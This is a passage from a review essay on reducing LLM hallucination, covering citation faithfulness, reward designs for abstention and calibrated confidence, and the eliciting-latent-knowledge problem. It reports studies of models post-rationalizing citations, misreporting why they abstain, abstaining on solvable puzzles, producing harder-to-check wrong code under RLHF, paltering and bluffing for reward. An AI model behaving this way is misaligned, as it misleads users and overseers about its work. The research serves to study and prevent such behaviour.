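Retrieval gives a model facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, close to the maximum possible given errors in the answer key. GPT-5 got 49% right in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, apparently without search. LLRX describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A search could have found the ruling.

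Citations also let people check an answer, and sometimes the answer key. The Department of Labor's tables, which served as the key, contradicted 181 of STARA's positive answers. Afane and colleagues could check those answers only because STARA cited its sources, and they found that 135 were right and the government's lawyers had missed the provisions. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They made this full correction only for STARA, so its lead over the commercial tools is somewhat overstated.

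Users have to follow the links to get this benefit. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Whether the cited source produced the answer

A model that has learned the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider the citation correct, because the page supports the statement, but not faithful, because the page did not cause the model to make it. Some systems search for support only after writing an answer, so their citations are unfaithful by design. When a model reads the documents first, it is less clear whether its citations are faithful.

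Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for retrieval, cites the documents it used. After the model answered a question with citations, the researchers copied a few words from a cited statement into a different document and asked again. A model that cites the documents it used shouldn't cite one just because it contains those words. Yet among answers that repeated the original statement, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

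In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with stricter controls. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

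Citations moved in this way for about 14% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model almost never cited the altered passage for the same claim. These rates are well below 57%, but the model was different, and Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers that did not repeat the original words.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. Rewarding correct answers therefore had little or no effect on how faithfully the agents cited their sources.

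One in seven is strictly the share of citations that Khan and Bhuyan could move, though they treat it as the share that are unfaithful. The original citation of the Ledger article may have been faithful until the added words changed how the model processed the text. A citation that stayed in place may also have been added to an answer that didn't come from the cited text. Changing the facts in the cited passage would be a more direct test. If the article named another actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article, the article could hardly have been the source of the answer. Wallat and colleagues propose such a test but didn't run it.

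### What a citation tells the reader

Whether an unfaithful citation misleads readers depends on what they take citations to mean. If they take a citation to mean that they can check the statement in the source, a correct one doesn't mislead them, however the model reached the answer. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for it is not being dishonest. Khan and Bhuyan take the stronger view that citing a source amounts to promising that the statement came from it. On that view, a correct and well-sourced answer can still mislead readers about how the model reached it.

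The difference matters most when sources disagree. If a model chooses an answer first and then finds a passage to support it, the citation shows that one source agrees, but not that the model considered the others. A lawyer who assumes that the system weighed the opposing cases would trust the answer too much. In the overnight programming example, a model might decide that the new code works and then cite a test log that happens to support this. The manager could open the log and find nothing wrong, but would still have no reason to expect the next summary to be based on the tests.

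A model that gives such a citation may be mistaken about itself rather than lying, since these experiments don't establish that it has any internal record of where its answer came from. Work such as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) has begun to study how models produce citations internally. Checking the answer against a key or following the link won't reveal the problem, because a citation added afterward can look identical to one for a source the model actually used. Customers' complaints about wrong answers therefore put little pressure on developers to fix it.

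Systems sometimes indicate where an answer came from. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its own knowledge. Some of these replies earned partial credit.

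## Experiments that train models to abstain or state their confidence

Retrieval gives a model better material but doesn't teach it what to do when a search finds nothing. Several research groups have tried to teach this by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. Some give different scores to a right answer, an "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Others have the model state a probability with each answer and score that probability by whether the answer was right.

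### How ordinary training removes "I don't know"

Reasoning training usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects abstention. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on questions that nobody could answer as worded.

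After ordinary training, three of the four models declined at most 9% of the questions on any of three unanswerable test sets, although the training prompts had invited them to reply "I don't know". One problem originally said that a blackboard holds consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and that after someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has no unique answer, but a model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37.

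*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. A common training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times, then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If wrong answers and abstentions score the same, an abstention scores below average whenever another attempt is right. When no attempt is right, all attempts score the same and the model learns nothing, so training under this scoring never makes abstaining more likely.

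Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from declining 1% of unanswerable word problems to declining 81%. It also declined 94% of factual questions without an answer, such as where all the aliens are, up from 1%. Accuracy on solvable mathematics problems usually fell by no more than five percentage points, but it fell by up to ten on one small set. The smallest model hardly learned to decline.

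The factual result is hard to interpret because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual set. The reward also gave nothing for declining a solvable problem, so guessing was still the better strategy when the model couldn't find the solution. This training can teach a model to notice a faulty question, but it doesn't reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a valid one.

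### Warning models about penalties

Telling a model that errors will be penalized would be easier than retraining it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li tried this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximize their expected score.

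No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. In a test on school mathematics, a DeepSeek model wrote that a question about two salaries left out one person's raise and that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then answered 99,076.92, which was marked wrong.

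The models did respond somewhat to the stated penalty on graduate-level science questions, where they made more errors. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of these questions with no stated penalty and on 21% at a penalty of 100. Newer models seem more responsive, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 generally abstained more as the penalty rose.

A more elaborate prompt can also help. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, list the information a question required and rate their confidence in each item. Each model answered only if its average rating reached 0.9. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. But right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%, so the procedure removed roughly two right answers for every wrong one. Withholding answers at random would have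 removed between six and seven right answers for every wrong one, so the ratings carried some information about which answers were wrong.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Wei and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, an abstention scores above its group's average whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, so training encourages it where the model usually fails and discourages it elsewhere. They trained two open models on factual questions from a set called CRAG, with another model grading the replies against reference answers. Llama 3.1 8B had these results on CRAG when it also received retrieved documents:

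| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with no credit for declining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with the three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the middle row, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1. That is a much better trade-off than Şenol's prompt achieved, though on different questions and models. Giving the model half a point for abstaining made it decline more often (33.7%) and lowered its net score.

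The behaviour carried over to three other sets of factual questions. The hardest was MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Wrong answers on it fell from 73.0% to 15.9%, while right answers rose slightly to 15.0%. Wrong answers still outnumbered right ones, so declining every question would have scored a little higher. On school mathematics, which the training didn't cover, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose by 1.6 percentage points.

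Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. The developer chooses the penalty, which determines how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than declining. They trained separate models with penalties from 0 to 10 on hard competition mathematics (Qwen3.5-4B) and on medical multiple-choice questions (Qwen3-1.7B). Each cell below gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

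| Penalty for an error | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 |
| 2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. In medicine, the same penalty removed more than a third of the right answers. With a penalty of 5, the medical model almost never answered, and with a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of questions.

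The medical model was much worse at choosing what to decline. Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions that each penalty-1 model declined and gave them to the corresponding model trained without a penalty. In mathematics, that model got 34% of them right, compared with 88.5% of all questions. In medicine, it got 38% right, compared with 50% overall. A model may detect a failing calculation more easily than a misremembered drug interaction. But the medical model was also smaller, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

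Abstention carried over from these short medical questions to MedQA, a set of much longer descriptions of clinical cases. At a penalty of 5, 86% of the model's answers were right, but it answered only 5.6% of the questions. Each subject had its own trained model, so these tests don't show whether a model that learned to abstain in mathematics would also abstain in medicine.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single mathematics model with the penalty stated in each prompt, but it adapted little to different stakes. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A product that answers both casual and medical questions would need a model that abstains more when the stakes are higher.

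### Whether an abstention is itself honest

A model trained to abstain can say "I don't know" about a problem it could have solved. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found cases where a model trained with a penalty of 10 followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but abstained one step before the solution. It abstained on 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the unpenalized model always solved. Of 44 abstentions they examined, 59% cited effort or time, in phrases such as "This is taking too long". There was some basis for this reason, since the prompt told models to abstain if they could not finish within a length limit. But the reward favors abstaining whenever an answer is too risky, whatever reason the model gives.

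Models also misreport why they abstain even without such training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions that models had answered with an "Unknown" option, removed that option, and asked again. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained earlier, in at least 94.6% of cases they said the question was unanswerable, which could lead a user to stop looking for an answer that exists.

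### Rewarding a stated probability

A model that gives its best answer with an honest probability avoids both bluffing and refusing needlessly. To train a model to do this, developers need a reward that favors honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule provides this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe.

The Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is proper. Suppose a model believes that its answer has a probability *p* of being right, and states *q*. Its expected penalty is

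$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A model that is 30% sure loses an average of 0.21 points if it states 30%, and 0.57 if it states 90%. Squaring the gap is essential, because if the penalty were the plain gap, the same model would lose an average of 0.42 points by stating 30% but only 0.30 by stating 0%, so it would score better by exaggerating its doubt.

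Rewarding calibration alone has a loophole. A model could name an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true belief, its expected reward is *p*². An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.64 on average, one that is 30% likely earns 0.09, and the absurd answer earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and stating its true confidence in it.

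Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score and other proper rules whose penalties have an upper limit. It fails for the logarithmic score, which is also proper but penalizes confident errors without limit. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, the expected reward for honesty is negative whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so the absurd answer becomes the better choice.

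The researchers call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

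| | Before training | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions like those in training** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets, average** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the familiar questions and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with that error rate would have the same calibration error if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

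The method did better than ordinary training on new subjects, but a calibration error of 0.21 is large. When the model reports 80% confidence, its answers could easily be right only 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. Training on mathematics instead produced a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects.

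RLCR's AUROC, near 0.7, is also at the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues found for other confidence signals. The training taught the model to stop overstating its confidence but did less to help it identify which answers were wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training their own RLCR model on mathematics and withholding its answers below a confidence threshold. The methods performed similarly at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers to under 3% of questions, but the RLCR model answered only 42.7% correctly, against 62.9% for the model trained directly to abstain. Direct training seems better if the developer knows the stakes in advance, but a model that states its confidence can serve users with different stakes, since each can choose their own threshold.

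### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and short trivia questions. Their selector is a copy of the model with a small set of additional trained parameters. They trained it on 8,000 answers, each labelled right or wrong, to estimate the chance that an answer is right. They also compared it with a simpler filter that uses the original model's P(True), corrected for overconfidence.

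The researchers tested each method at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. They trained the selector on one question set, TriviaQA, and tested it without adjustment on another, NQ-Open.

| Questions answered, and errors among the answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4%, 42.9% wrong | 57.1%, 74.1% wrong |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 28–46%, 22–31% wrong | 10–23%, 49–59% wrong |
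| Simple filter | 20.2%, 23.0% wrong | 10.7%, 63.6% wrong |
| Trained selector | 30.9%, 14.5% wrong | 9.5%, 43.0% wrong |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered about 50% more questions than the simple filter, with a lower error rate. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced guessing compared with the prompt alone, but its net scores were slightly below the simple filter's on average. The differences among its four versions were too inconsistent across repeated runs to show that any was best. These runs used only 504 training questions, so they are little evidence against the larger gains Wei and colleagues reported.

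Terven and colleagues identify a possible difficulty. If the model answers on every attempt, raising the penalty for errors does not change how the attempts compare, because every score shifts by the same amount. The model has to abstain occasionally before training can teach it when to abstain.

None of the methods carried over well to NQ-Open, where even the selector scored below a program that always abstains. Strict grading explains part of this, because it rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording. Correcting the grades on the answers that a person reviewed brought the selector's score closer to zero but not above it.

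A selector changes which answers the user sees but doesn't make the model less likely to guess. That may be enough for a trivia service. But if the company then uses the same model to write code overnight, a selector trained to recognize wrong trivia answers gives the manager no particular reason to trust the model's report.

### Longer answers and missing answer keys

These training experiments all used questions with short final answers, and none tested whether the behaviour carries over to longer texts such as a biography, a legal memo or a report on a day's work. A single score for a long text wouldn't identify which of thirty claims the model should have withheld. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that addresses this without training. The system splits a draft into separate claims, estimates how uncertain each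 one is and removes the least reliable. Developers could in principle reward a model for each claim separately, but someone would need to check every claim.

The studies also depended on knowing the right reply, whether from an answer key or because the researchers had made the question unanswerable. None of them tested work without a known right reply, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave anything beyond exact checking to future research. The mathematics suggests what could go wrong. If a checker accepts some wrong answers, the Brier score rewards a model for stating the chance that the checker will accept its answer. Suppose an answer is 30% likely to be right and the checker catches half of all wrong answers. The checker will accept it with a probability of

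$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

The model then gets the most reward by stating 65%. Its confidence will appear perfectly calibrated to anyone who uses the same checker, but users will be wrong to rely on it.

A developer could avoid this by training only on questions with reliable answer keys and hoping that the habit spreads. Results on new subjects are only somewhat encouraging. Wei and colleagues' models kept most of their caution on other short factual questions, but RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and Terven and colleagues' selector was no longer worth using. Moving from trivia to a report that can't be verified is a bigger change than any of these.

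### Whether users would accept more doubt

Even if the training works, users may leave a product that often says it doesn't know, as Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in 2025. Some evidence supports this. People in experiments by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues preferred flattering models, and OpenAI's reliance on users' ratings contributed to the excessive praise it had to withdraw in 2025. But people who dislike criticism of their conduct can still welcome an admission of ignorance about a drug dose. Neither case tested whether people abandon a model that admits ignorance, and the training experiments didn't involve users.

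Companies have been willing to sell models that often decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Everyday questions are presumably easier, so users would see fewer refusals.

A model can also abstain more often without giving users fewer correct answers. Two older open models in the same test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Gemma's additional replies were all wrong, so customers would have little reason to miss them. An analyst whose errors have consequences has more reason to notice this than a casual user, so the objection probably has more force for free consumer chatbots than for professional tools.

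A product can also act on an abstention before the user sees it. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first, then to progressively bolder ones until one answered. When the sequence stopped before the boldest model, it got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.5 model calls per problem. The boldest model alone also got 88.5% right, but 11.4% wrong. With the sequence, a user would get as many right answers and about 40% fewer wrong ones, for roughly 50% more computing.

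Refusing to answer is often the least useful way for a model to express doubt. If a system has good evidence for where an event happened but not when, it can give the place and leave out the date, as *Training-Free Interventions* recommends. *KGHaluBench* proposes that a model that can't answer should tell users how to find reliable information themselves.

A hedged answer, which Yona and colleagues prefer, also avoids the "utility tax" of withholding right answers. The experiments support their view that this tax can be large. RLCR lost 0.9 points of right answers on familiar questions but gave a usable probability for each, while the medical model with a penalty of 5 lost 44 of its 50 points.

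Hedging only partly answers the objection, because users who want a confident tone may dislike "probably" as much as "I don't know". A competitor could attract those users with a model that sounds sure. Developers who train on users' ratings could also undo their model's calibration, if users rate the confident version of an answer higher before they find out whether it was right.

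## Experiments on answers that a checker cannot verify

A developer who can't grade a model's answers to hard questions could train it on easy ones and hope that it stays honest on the rest. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this could fail for any model that has more information than its checker.

### Two ways to earn a perfect score

The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast people like best. The diamond can be stolen even if the forecast looks good, because the camera would still show a diamond if a thief replaced the real one with a fake. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the fake, so it presumably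 contains the information that the real diamond is gone.

To get at this information, the owner adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator states in words what the predictor represents. The human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the footage would believe.

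Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes, and thieves take the diamond in 100 of them. If the people labelling the scenes notice every theft, both reporters get all 1,000 right, and their scores give training no reason to prefer either. If the labellers miss five thefts, the human simulator scores higher:

| Scenes | Label | Direct translator's score | Human simulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
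| 900 with the diamond safe | Safe | 900 | 900 |
| 95 thefts that labellers notice | Gone | 95 | 95 |
| 5 thefts that labellers miss | Safe | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 995 | 1,000 |

If a thief later uses a fake that nobody could spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training on behaviour alone is a formal version of this argument.

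### Whether honest reporting is easier to learn

Training could plausibly produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is and the most natural way to answer may be to look that up. The human simulator needs a model of how people understand the world, which seems like a lot to learn just to answer questions about a diamond. A developer could add to the direct translator's advantage by penalizing complicated reporters.

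Christiano and colleagues reply that the advantage depends on the size of the predictor. The human simulator only has to be as complicated as human understanding, which stays the same as AI systems grow, but the translator may have to keep getting more complicated, with no obvious limit. At some point, imitating a person would be simpler than translating. For example, if the predictor represented a room as atoms, even counting the people in it would take a long chain of definitions.

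They examined other remedies in the same way, by looking for a case in which each would fail:

- **Penalizing slow reporters.** This seemed more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator has to reason through the scene again. But if the training scenes are easy to reason about, imitating a person may still be quicker.
- **Making the reporter answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before the predictor has worked out the footage.** Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody could notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe remains open. The human simulator can therefore answer sooner.
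- **Getting better labels, from the person who planned a trick or from people with AI assistants.** The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person available. It would still fail when the predictor relied on something that no person or assistant understood.
- **Comparing answers across many similar scenes.** A reporter could learn to give answers that are consistent enough to pass the comparison.

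The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. One proposal used the fact that the truth often changes gradually while appearances change suddenly. For example, in a series of thefts, a thief might put a screen showing a safe diamond in front of the camera, faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". A developer could therefore penalize sudden switches. This fails if the predictor stores its information in something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. The Center found counterexamples to all the main families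 of proposals.

These counterexamples only need to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however a model reasoned. The argument is therefore not evidence that most trained models are human simulators. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists.

### An early test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human ratings, which another model usually predicts.

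In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained on human ratings, either of arguments about such stories or of chatbot replies in general. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs and was rewarded for each one that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate people, who in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

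They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program. These judgments measured the effect of training but were not used as its reward.

| Before training → after | Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | Questions, reward from general ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
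| All verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in outputs judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. The programming model's incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

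Later work has seriously weakened the question-answering result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique presented in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 (roughly 360 words). GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward saw none of the story. Neither it nor the model being trained had the information to identify the right answers, so training could mostly only reward arguments that sounded right. In a rerun of the original experiment, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

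Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. They reran only one of the two question-answering settings and used no human judges.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that common training software also cuts long texts, and that people with little time can't read a long article to check an answer. This justifies withholding the full text from the checker better than it justifies withholding it from the model. The vault argument is about models that know more than their checkers, but a model that hasn't seen the story doesn't know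 the answer either. The experiment therefore suggests that training can produce persuasive guessing, but it is little evidence that training teaches a model to hide what it knows.

The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code also cut about a third of the programming problems short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, and they accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Carroll had worked on an earlier study of that incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated feedback.

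A model can also mislead people without making a statement that a checker could reject. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how much four tactics harmed the decisions of people who consulted an AI assistant in a marketplace. One tactic was paltering, which means misleading people with selected true statements, so a checker that verified each statement separately would miss it. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm. After RLHF, paltering was more harmful and vague wording was less so.

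### When a bluff pays

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, and tested the result on tasks where they controlled exactly what the checker could verify.

In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. One function, for example, should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression but uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term is 9, but the function returns 7, which proves that it is buggy. The model can also answer "correct", but tests can't prove this because an untested input might still fail.

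A counterexample gets a reward of *r* if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The answer "correct" always gets *b*, because the checker accepts it without checking. If the program is buggy, "correct" is a bluff, but not necessarily a lie, because the model might not have noticed the bug.

As in the abstention experiments, training favours answers that score above their group's average. Let *p* be the share of attempted counterexamples that work, so an attempt earns *pr* on average. If *k* of the *n* answers about a buggy program are bluffs, the expected average score of the group is

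$$\frac{k\,b + (n-k)\,pr}{n}$$

Subtracting this from the payoffs gives each answer's expected advantage over the group:

$$\text{bluff: } \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr) \qquad\qquad \text{attempt: } \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training therefore favours the honest attempt exactly when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Suppose a bluff gets a reward of *b* = 0.60 and an attempt at a counterexample succeeds with probability *p* = 0.75. If a working counterexample gets *r* = 0.70 and a failed attempt gets 0, attempts average *pr* = 0.525. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the mean reward is then 0.5625. Bluffs score 0.0375 above the mean and attempts average 0.0375 below it, so training makes bluffs more common. If *r* is 1.00 instead, attempts average 0.75 and training makes them more common. The ratio *pr*/*b* is 0.875 in the first case and 1.25 in the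 second.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, because a computer can generate and grade as many as needed. The model decides whether a goal follows from the facts. It can back up "yes" with a proof, and "no" with a list of everything that does follow. A program could check both answers, but the researchers gave a reward of *b* for a "yes" without a proof so that it would work like "correct" in the programming task. A "no" with a valid list received a reward of *r*.

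As a control, they trained some models on a lottery. It paid for "no" at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the list was valid. The checker and the lottery therefore paid the same on average at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. For puzzles where the right answer was "no", these are the shares on which a model with 3 billion parameters still gave that answer after 100 training steps (160 for the row at 0.95):

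| *pr*/*b* at the start | Trained with the checker | Trained with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in every run | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven combinations of model and task, including two models that judged programs. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as the model giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. The formula uses only the two rewards and a success rate measured before reinforcement learning, so a developer could apply it before starting a training run.

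### Why honesty is a race

The checked runs that started with a ratio of 0.95 should have collapsed under the simple formula, but all four recovered because *p* changed. Practice with the checker raised the model's success rate on the puzzles from 77% to between 86% and 87%. This lifted the ratio to at least 1.06, and training favours honest attempts once the ratio is above 1.

Until then, however, training favours bluffs, and the more the model bluffs, the less it practises the honest answer. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises enough while attempts are still common, but if attempts stop first, the model has nothing left to improve. At 0.95, honest answers fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering. At 0.93, two runs that looked alike for the first 30 steps ended with very different results.

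The lottery control confirms that improvement made the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov compared nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold. With the checker, five ended mostly honest, two collapsed and two ended in between. With the lottery, all nine collapsed.

They also recorded a prediction before testing harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. Their model of the race gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered fully, but they ended with 20% to 47% honest answers, compared with at most 0.2% for the three lottery runs. These are too few runs to test the exact odds, but they ended in the predicted order.

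### Paying too little and too much

Models that start just above the threshold often become less honest before they improve, because "correct" is also the right answer for correct programs. As training rewards the model for accepting those, it becomes more inclined to accept everything, including buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only if

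$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here κ is the pull of the correct programs, which they calculate as

$$\kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

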